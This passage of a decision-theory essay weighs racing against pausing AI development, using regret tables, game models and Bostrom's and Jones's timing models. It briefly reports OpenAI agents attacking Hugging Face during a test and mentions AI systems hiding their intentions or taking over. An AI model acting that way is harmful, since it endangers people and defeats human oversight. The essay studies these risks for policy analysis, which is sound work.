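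The algebra is exact, but its inputs are judgements. The 18 months, the 75% and the year of permitted delay come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that a government cap on risk would reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that cap as a 12-month pause and set the fitted productivity to the value that gives 40%. No experiment has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The policy also works less well if lessons from early systems don't apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, productivity has to be at least 107% of the fitted value.

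Like maximin, this kind of guarantee depends only on the worst state on the list. The regulator has to decide which levels of research productivity are too low to take seriously, because no policy can guarantee the ceiling if research might achieve nothing. Gardiner's version of maximin requires the same kind of rough probability judgement to exclude far-fetched threats.

### A second regret table

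Gan also tests simpler rules at several levels of productivity, providing enough figures for a second regret table. The payoffs below are percentage chances of avoiding catastrophe. The first three columns come from Gan's results, with the danger of the systems adjusted so that full speed always has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The fourth column is invented and corresponds to S3. In it, any delay allows another catastrophe that the AI would have prevented.

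| Option | Fitted productivity | A quarter of that | Research achieves nothing | Fitted productivity, and delay is fatal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 58.6 |
| Same pace, more safety research | 54.1 | 32.4 | 25 | 54.1 | **29.5** |
| Minimum shares | 83.6 | 40.3 | 19.7 | 0 | 54.1 |
| Safety pause | 79.8 | 45.5 | 29.9 | 0 | 54.1 |
| Lag on research systems | 31.8 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 0 | 54.1 |

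The second option moves computing power from customers to safety research without slowing development. "Minimum shares" reserves 25% of computing power for safety and cuts the share for improving AI from the usual 50% to 7.7%. The safety pause stops work on improving AI for a year, starting in the second month, and moves that work's computing power to safety research. Under the lag, developers use 21-month-old AI systems for their research.

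With Gan's three columns alone, the safety pause wins easily. Its largest regret is only 3.8, and it has a better chance than full speed in every column. But this comparison is one-sided, because those columns cover only dangers from AI itself, and delay does no harm in any of them.

The fourth column raises the safety pause's largest regret to 54.1, close to full speed's 58.6. Minimax regret now selects the second option, because it makes AI safer without any delay. RDM analysts look for this kind of alternative when two policies fail in different futures. Customers give up services under this option, but the payoffs in this table don't include that loss.

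The safety pause also does better than full speed even when research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so developers afterwards move faster through the later, more dangerous stages and spend less time exposed to them. This assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, the faster pace after a pause could cancel the benefit. The benefit also depends on when the pause starts. When research achieves nothing, a year's pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe, because an already dangerous system stays in use for longer.

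The table leaves out the risk ceiling because Gan gives no result for it when research achieves nothing. If research were a quarter as productive as the fitted value, keeping to the ceiling would take 52 months of delay and raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 95%. The monthly hazard would be low, but it would last for years. A ceiling on monthly risk can therefore be worse than racing if safety research is weak.

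### Probabilities inside the cells

Minimax regret needs no probabilities for the columns, but every payoff in this table is a probability. Filling in the cell for full speed requires estimating how likely it is to end in catastrophe, and estimates differ widely. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%.

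If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 10% instead of 75%, and the hazards of the other options fall in the same proportion, the largest regret is about 9 for full speed and about 95 for the safety pause. Keeping the same pace with more safety research still has the smallest, at about 3. Racing's largest regret is smaller than pausing's whenever the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 72%. Two people could therefore apply the same rule to the same states and still disagree because they estimate that chance differently.

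Splitting the states until every payoff was 0 or 100 wouldn't solve this, because every option's largest regret would then be 100 and they would all tie, as they did in the canonical state space.

It seems better to use the probabilities openly and calculate break-even points. Let r be the chance that another catastrophe strikes during the delay and that AI built at full speed would have prevented it. Racing and the safety pause are equally good when:

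[chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe with the pause] × (1 − r) = [the same chance at full speed]

With the fitted productivity, this gives r = 1 − 25/79.8, or about 69%. The other thresholds are:

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Fitted productivity | A quarter of that | Research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69% | 45% | 16% |
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 1% |

Someone who accepts the first row should race only if another preventable catastrophe is quite likely within about a year. Someone who accepts the last figure in the second row should race even if the chance of that catastrophe is only a little over 1%. People who disagree about racing could use such a table to see whether they disagree about AI or about the other danger.

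### Rivals who react

A column headed "the rival races" would repeat the mistake of the smoker who uses "dies young" as a state, because a country's own choice can affect whether its rival races. If the country pauses, its rival may pause too, or may speed up to take the lead.

Roussel and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two countries that each race or pause. Racing improves a country's chance of building superintelligence first, but a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of it, which ruins both countries, while a country that wins after pausing has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control is worth −C.

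An outcome is stable if neither country would do better by changing its own choice. A mutual pause is stable if this holds for both countries:

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. If two countries are equally matched, W is 1 (so the loser gets nothing) and σ is 0.1, a mutual pause is stable once C reaches about 1.6. At that value, losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A mutual race is also stable until C reaches about 8.9. Between those values, each country would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and would race if it didn't.

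A large lead makes agreement harder. If the leading country has a 90% chance of winning, the other country has little to lose by racing and will join a pause only if C is at least about 3.7. The leader would pause even alone once C is about 1, so between those values the leader pauses and the country behind races. Agreement becomes easier if the technology is more uncertain or the winner's advantage is smaller. With equally matched countries, either raising σ to 0.2 or reducing W to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8.

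This is a useful answer to the claim that a pause could never be in a country's interest. It doesn't show that a pause is likely. The model assumes that pausing removes all the danger and that the contest ends as soon as one country wins. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and point to expert statements, polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. More recent events are less encouraging. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. (Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban.)

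To turn the game into a regret table, each column has to describe how the rival would respond to either choice. There are four possibilities. The payoffs below use the formulas of Roussel and colleagues for equally matched countries, with W at 1, σ at 0.1 and C at 3, all multiplied by 100:

| Option | Rival races regardless | Rival pauses regardless | Rival copies | Rival does the opposite | Largest regret |
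|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | −2.5 | 32.7 | −2.5 | 32.7 | 52.5 |
| Pausing | −18.5 | 50 | 50 | −18.5 | 51.2 |
| Pausing only if inspectors confirm that the rival has paused | −2.5 | 50 | 50 | −2.5 | **35.2** |

With just the first two columns, which treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, the largest regrets would be 17.3 for racing and 16 for pausing. Both figures are much too small because they leave out the cases with the most regret. Racing's regret is largest when the rival would have joined a pause, and pausing's is largest when the rival takes advantage of one. With all four columns, pausing is only slightly better than racing, and racing would be better if C were below about 2.9.

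The third option does much better than both. At worst, the inspectors find that the rival is still racing, and both countries race. This option's advantage depends entirely on whether the inspections work. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement, which would help make this option available.

Gan represents the rival only through the deadline. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If that estimate is right, a year's delay is acceptable however the rival responds. But the rival could catch up sooner if news of the pause led it to invest more, and the regulator would then have set the deadline too late.

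### Preparing for either course

Some proposals don't require a choice between racing and pausing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be dangerous for the United States, but they don't propose restricting the pace of development. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled military forces. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It is meant to help whatever course AGI takes and to leave leaders with more choices later.

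A regret table can combine such measures with either racing or pausing. Suppose the measures raised the payoff of every extinction on the running table from 0 to 20, because some people would survive, and lowered every other payoff by 2. Racing would then have payoffs of 98, 20, 78 and 20, and pausing would have 88, 83, 20 and 20. If the table also keeps the two original options, the largest regret is 65 for racing with the measures and 85 without them, and 60 for pausing with the measures and 80 without them. Minimax regret clearly favours the measures, but the gap between racing and pausing is still five points.

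Those numbers are favourable to Rideout, which is mainly about conflict between countries. Better defences against a rival's army might do little in S2, where the danger comes from the AI itself. The strategy is therefore a good addition to either option, but it can't replace a decision about how fast to build AI.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, similarly argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They believe that some such measures would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. If so, the measures would cause hardly any regret even where they proved unnecessary. Like other adaptive plans, though, this one depends on early warning.

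### The best case for each side's numbers

Racers can reject the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is nearer to the 5% or 10% that AI researchers typically give, a pause can remove little danger, and a modest chance of another catastrophe outweighs that benefit. Racers can also argue that a pause by one country would not stop the technology. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This case belongs in the column of the table of rivals where the rival does the opposite, which is where pausing has its largest regret.

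Racers can also argue that stronger AI systems will make better subjects and assistants for safety research, so stopping now would be a waste. Gan gives this some support. If research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin a year's pause is after about nine months. But the gain from waiting is small, since the later pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate one. This supports racing first and pausing later, but not racing without a pause. Finally, racers can count what people lose while they wait for AI's benefits, which none of these tables include.

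Pausers can reply that an early delay adds less danger than a late one. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three of the 18 months, so waiting at the start adds very little. They can also argue that a rival that understands the danger has its own reasons to slow down, because losing control of AI would ruin the country that built it as well as everyone else. Amodei argues that developers can learn a great deal from current systems, and that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if they used it well. He also points to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test, and warns that within six to twelve months more capable ones could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

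The pausers' case is stronger if the risk at full speed is near 75%, because even weak safety research then reduces the risk by more than most other dangers could plausibly add. If the risk is 5% or 10%, the racers must show both that a particular catastrophe is likely to strike during the delay and that faster AI would prevent it. A danger that AI couldn't prevent belongs in S4 and gives no reason to hurry.

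## Counting forgone benefits as the regret of pausing, 2003 to 2026

In the running table, pausing loses ten points in S1, where AI is safe, because the benefits arrive later. If the pause never ended, people would lose all of them. The benefits could include life-saving medical treatments and a lot of extra wealth. AI might also protect people from other dangers, but that protection is already counted in S3 and shouldn't be counted again in S1.

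Whether ten points is a fair figure depends on the length of the delay and on whose losses count. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could prevent most of those deaths, even a one-year delay would be a disaster for people now alive. It would hardly matter to someone who counts everyone who might live over the next billion years.

### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued from both points of view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered how many happy lives advanced technology could support across the reachable universe. Every year of delay loses some of those lives, a loss he thought extremely large. But he concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety before speed, because extinction would lose all of those lives. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of survival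 by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead counts only the interests of people who already exist. They will all die within decades if nothing changes, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He doesn't retract the earlier argument. In a note introducing the paper online, he explains that he left out the analysis for future generations because the paper was already long, and warns that other factors matter too.

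He starts by comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years. An immediate launch then gives a longer average life if:

(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any chance of extinction below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

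The 97% figure means only that the average life would be longer, not that anyone should accept such a risk. The average would be the same if 97% of people died and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. The figure also leaves out the obvious alternative of waiting until AI is safer.

### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. Let t be the delay in years, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The chance of extinction at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research continues. The average number of years a person can expect is:

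(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term counts the years before launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until launch by the chance that it goes well and by 1,400 years. The best delays for some of his starting assumptions are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
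| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk that AI kills everyone starts high and falls slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough if the risk falls quickly, and waiting achieves little if it hardly falls. Discounting future years by 3% a year generally lengthens the delays, while assuming that life after AI is twice as good shortens them. In a version that also assumes people are mildly averse to risk, an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting 8.4 years, by which time the risk is 20.6%.

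Bostrom also thinks safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for another year, and more slowly after that. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause starts when AGI arrives and lasts 1.3 years. If people could also bring AGI forward, they should build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress and on everyone's willingness to leave a finished AGI unused for more than a year.

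### What the model assumes about death

The model gives a figure for the loss in S1. The table below assumes that AI is safe whenever it arrives. It converts years of life into points, with extinction now at 0 and safe AI now at 100. For comparison, the last column treats the future as a billion years of advanced civilisation ending on a fixed date.

| Length of delay | Average years lost per person now alive | Points lost | Share of a billion-year future lost |
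|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34 | 2.4 | 0.0000001% |
| 10 years | 301 | 21 | 0.000001% |
| 30 years | 718 | 51 | 0.000003% |
| Permanent | 1,360 | 97 | Almost all |

The ten points in the running table correspond to a delay of a little over four years. For people now alive, a 30-year delay loses more than half of what a permanent halt would. For the long future, any delay on this scale is negligible, while a permanent halt is about as bad as extinction.

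The figures for short delays are too high, however. At a death rate of 1/40, 2.5% of people die each year, or about 205 million out of 8.2 billion. The real figure is 62 million, based on Bostrom's own number of 170,000 deaths a day. A constant rate can match the average time people have left to live, but it puts too many deaths in the next few years, because most people die old.

This biases the model towards launching too early. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula favours an immediate launch for any initial risk up to about 19%. With the real death rate, that limit is about 6%.

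The average also combines people whose interests conflict. Healthy people aged 20 to 25 already have the low death rate that AI is supposed to give everyone, so they would lose almost no life expectancy from a few years' delay. People who are old or seriously ill may not survive the delay. Bostrom accepts that they and people whose lives are going badly should prefer an earlier launch. He therefore argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay. A young person could object that they would then have to risk decades of life for a benefit they could have had later at lower risk.

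### Are the medical benefits real?

Ordinary medical research, or AI built only for medicine, could slow ageing during a pause without superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tests this possibility. In a scenario where AGI is available now and the initial risk is 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years at current death rates. If the death rate before launch fell to the level expected afterwards, the best pause would be 18 years, or nearly 34 with a lower discount rate. But the paper's main results don't include any chance of such advances. A decision maker who thinks they are likely should assign less regret to pausing.

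The 1,400 years are also an assumption. Nobody has shown that AI could stop ageing, and in the model everybody gets the treatment as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom himself expects medical advances from systems just short of AGI to be delayed by clinical trials and the need to reach patients around the world. Some of that delay would surely remain after AGI. The model also leaves out futures in which AI keeps people alive in misery or servitude, which could be worse than death.

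Critics object more fundamentally that existing people care about more than their own lifespans. They also want their children to live and humanity to continue. Bostrom says love for grandchildren favours waiting, but thinks love for parents and grandparents may roughly cancel it. That may be right about the timing of a safe launch, but it leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which no reason for launching sooner cancels.

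### Growth and the value of extra consumption

Wealth is harder to compare with survival. In a 2023 lecture (summarised by Markus' Academy, 2023), the economist Charles Jones presented two models in which a planner decides whether to use AI that brings both growth and a risk of extinction. He published the work as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, explains the simpler model for non-economists. Society can run AI for as long as it likes, and each year brings extra growth and a fixed chance of extinction. It should stop when:

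[value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption] = [growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction]

Surveys in the United States put the value of a year of life at about six times average yearly consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. How fast it rises depends on a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and if γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

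Suppose AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The rule then gives:

| γ | Years to run AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

If the yearly risk were 2%, the growth rate would be only five times the risk. A year of life is already worth six times yearly consumption, so in that case society should not run AI at all.

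The contrast is even greater if AI makes people infinitely rich. With γ at 1, infinite consumption has infinite utility and justifies any risk short of certain extinction. With γ at 2, if a year at today's consumption is worth 6, a year at infinite consumption is worth only 7. A society that would otherwise stay at today's level should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, and less if its economy would have grown without AI.

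In the second model, Jones finds that longer lives can justify much more risk than higher consumption can. Suppose people have a life expectancy of 100 years and discount their future by 1% a year. Halving their death rate increases the discounted length of their lives by a third, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction even for someone who cared nothing for extra wealth. The case against pausing therefore relies far more on medicine than on growth, and the assumptions about medicine are the weakest.

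In Jones's simple model, growth stops without AI. Houlden assumes 2% annual growth without it, which in one case shortens the best period for running AI from 37 years to 15. He also examines a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by a tenth or a twentieth. The pause raises the value of the future by up to about 3% or lowers it by a few tenths of a per cent, depending on γ, the discount rate and the size of the cut.

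In these models, getting the growth means accepting the danger. A later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), considers spending on safety, which could reduce the risk without giving up the benefits.

### A pause that never ends

The table of delays shows why a permanent halt needs its own entry. Opponents of long pauses have argued since 2023 that a temporary one could easily become indefinite. One opponent estimated a 10% to 50% chance of restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date.

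Some temporary moratoriums end and others become permanent. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a permanent phase-out. A pause on AI could become permanent if a government required developers to prove that AI is safe, which may be impossible if an AI system can hide its intentions. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities, so each extension would make the next one more tempting.

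Bostrom adds that people tend to put off a frightening step each time its date arrives. Even without that tendency, the people in charge may always be too young and healthy to feel much urgency. He considers a pause by a single leading developer the least likely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up, and a strict international ban the most likely, because no country could carry on the work.

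The critics also warn that a long pause would need intrusive policing. As computing gets cheaper, more people could train dangerous systems, and a government might have to watch all of them. Supporters of a pause reply that states already control nuclear material without a world police state. They also think governments would end a pause sooner than accept a police state. The comparison with nuclear material fits today's huge data centres better than a future in which a small computer is enough to train a dangerous system.

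Bostrom also warns of secret military projects, a shift of research to less careful countries and a loss of credibility if people pause too early. Many of these warnings describe a pause that fails to stop development. They can't all apply in full alongside a permanent loss of AI, because research would move abroad only if other countries could evade the ban, and such a ban is unlikely to deprive humanity of AI forever. A regret table should therefore list the consequences of an evaded pause and a permanent one separately.

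### A ten-year delay under two ethical views

We can now calculate the regret of a ten-year delay, with these assumptions:

- Racing means launching superintelligence now, and pausing means launching it in exactly ten years.
- AI may be safe whenever it arrives. Alternatively, launching it now kills everyone at once, and ten years of safety work would prevent this. In a third state, another catastrophe kills everyone halfway through the delay, and AI would have prevented it.
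- Until launch, 2.5% of people die each year. A successful launch immediately gives everyone 1,400 years on average, and no other treatment extends life.
- The first view counts every year lived by people now alive equally, with no discount for later years and no adjustment for quality.
- The second view counts years of advanced civilisation, which can last until a fixed date a billion years from now. Years before the launch count for nothing.

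The regrets are:

| State | Racing: years per person now alive | Pausing: years per person now alive | Racing: years of civilisation | Pausing: years of civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe | 0 | 301 | 0 | 10 |
| AI launched now kills everyone | 1,099 | 0 | 999,999,990 | 0 |
| Another catastrophe strikes during the delay | 0 | 1,395 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |

Minimax regret selects racing on both views. On the second view, the margin is only ten years in a billion, which is too small to base a decision on.

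Once probabilities are assigned, the two views can lead to different choices. Suppose the other catastrophe has a 1% chance. If only people now alive count, racing is better unless the chance that AI launched now would kill everyone is above 22%. If the long future counts too, pausing is better as soon as that chance is slightly above 1%. At 10%, then, racing is better on the first view and pausing is better on the second.

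Much of that disagreement comes from the inflated death rate. At the real rate, fewer than 8% of people now alive would die during the ten years. The regret of pausing when AI is safe then falls from 301 years to about 97. The first view's threshold falls from 22% to about 8%, so both views now favour pausing at 10%.

A 5% chance that the delay never ends raises the threshold from about 8% to 12% on the first view and from 1% to 6% on the second. At 10%, the first view favours racing again. People who want a pause for the sake of future generations therefore have a strong reason to make sure it can end.

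### Do a lost benefit and a lost life belong on one scale?

Someone who dies of cancer because a pause delayed the cure loses as much as someone of the same age and health who dies in an AI catastrophe. The table should count both deaths on the same scale, even though inaction caused the first.

Counting extra centuries of life is more doubtful. If every year counts equally, a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 lives of 40 years, and few people would gamble on those terms. Bostrom points out that most would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death. He adjusts for this only modestly, and people who would refuse much better odds need a larger adjustment. Wealth can go on the same scale if the analyst states how fast extra consumption loses value (γ), but then the choice of γ can matter more than the growth forecast.

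People who might never exist are different because no one can ask them what risk they would accept, and counting them in full makes almost every loss to the living irrelevant. It seems better to report their loss separately, as the table above does, and to require anyone who combines the two figures to justify the weights.

The surgery comparison also fails on consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but if a few governments or companies launch superintelligence, everyone has to take the risk. A longer average life doesn't give those who want to take the risk a right to impose it on those who would rather wait.
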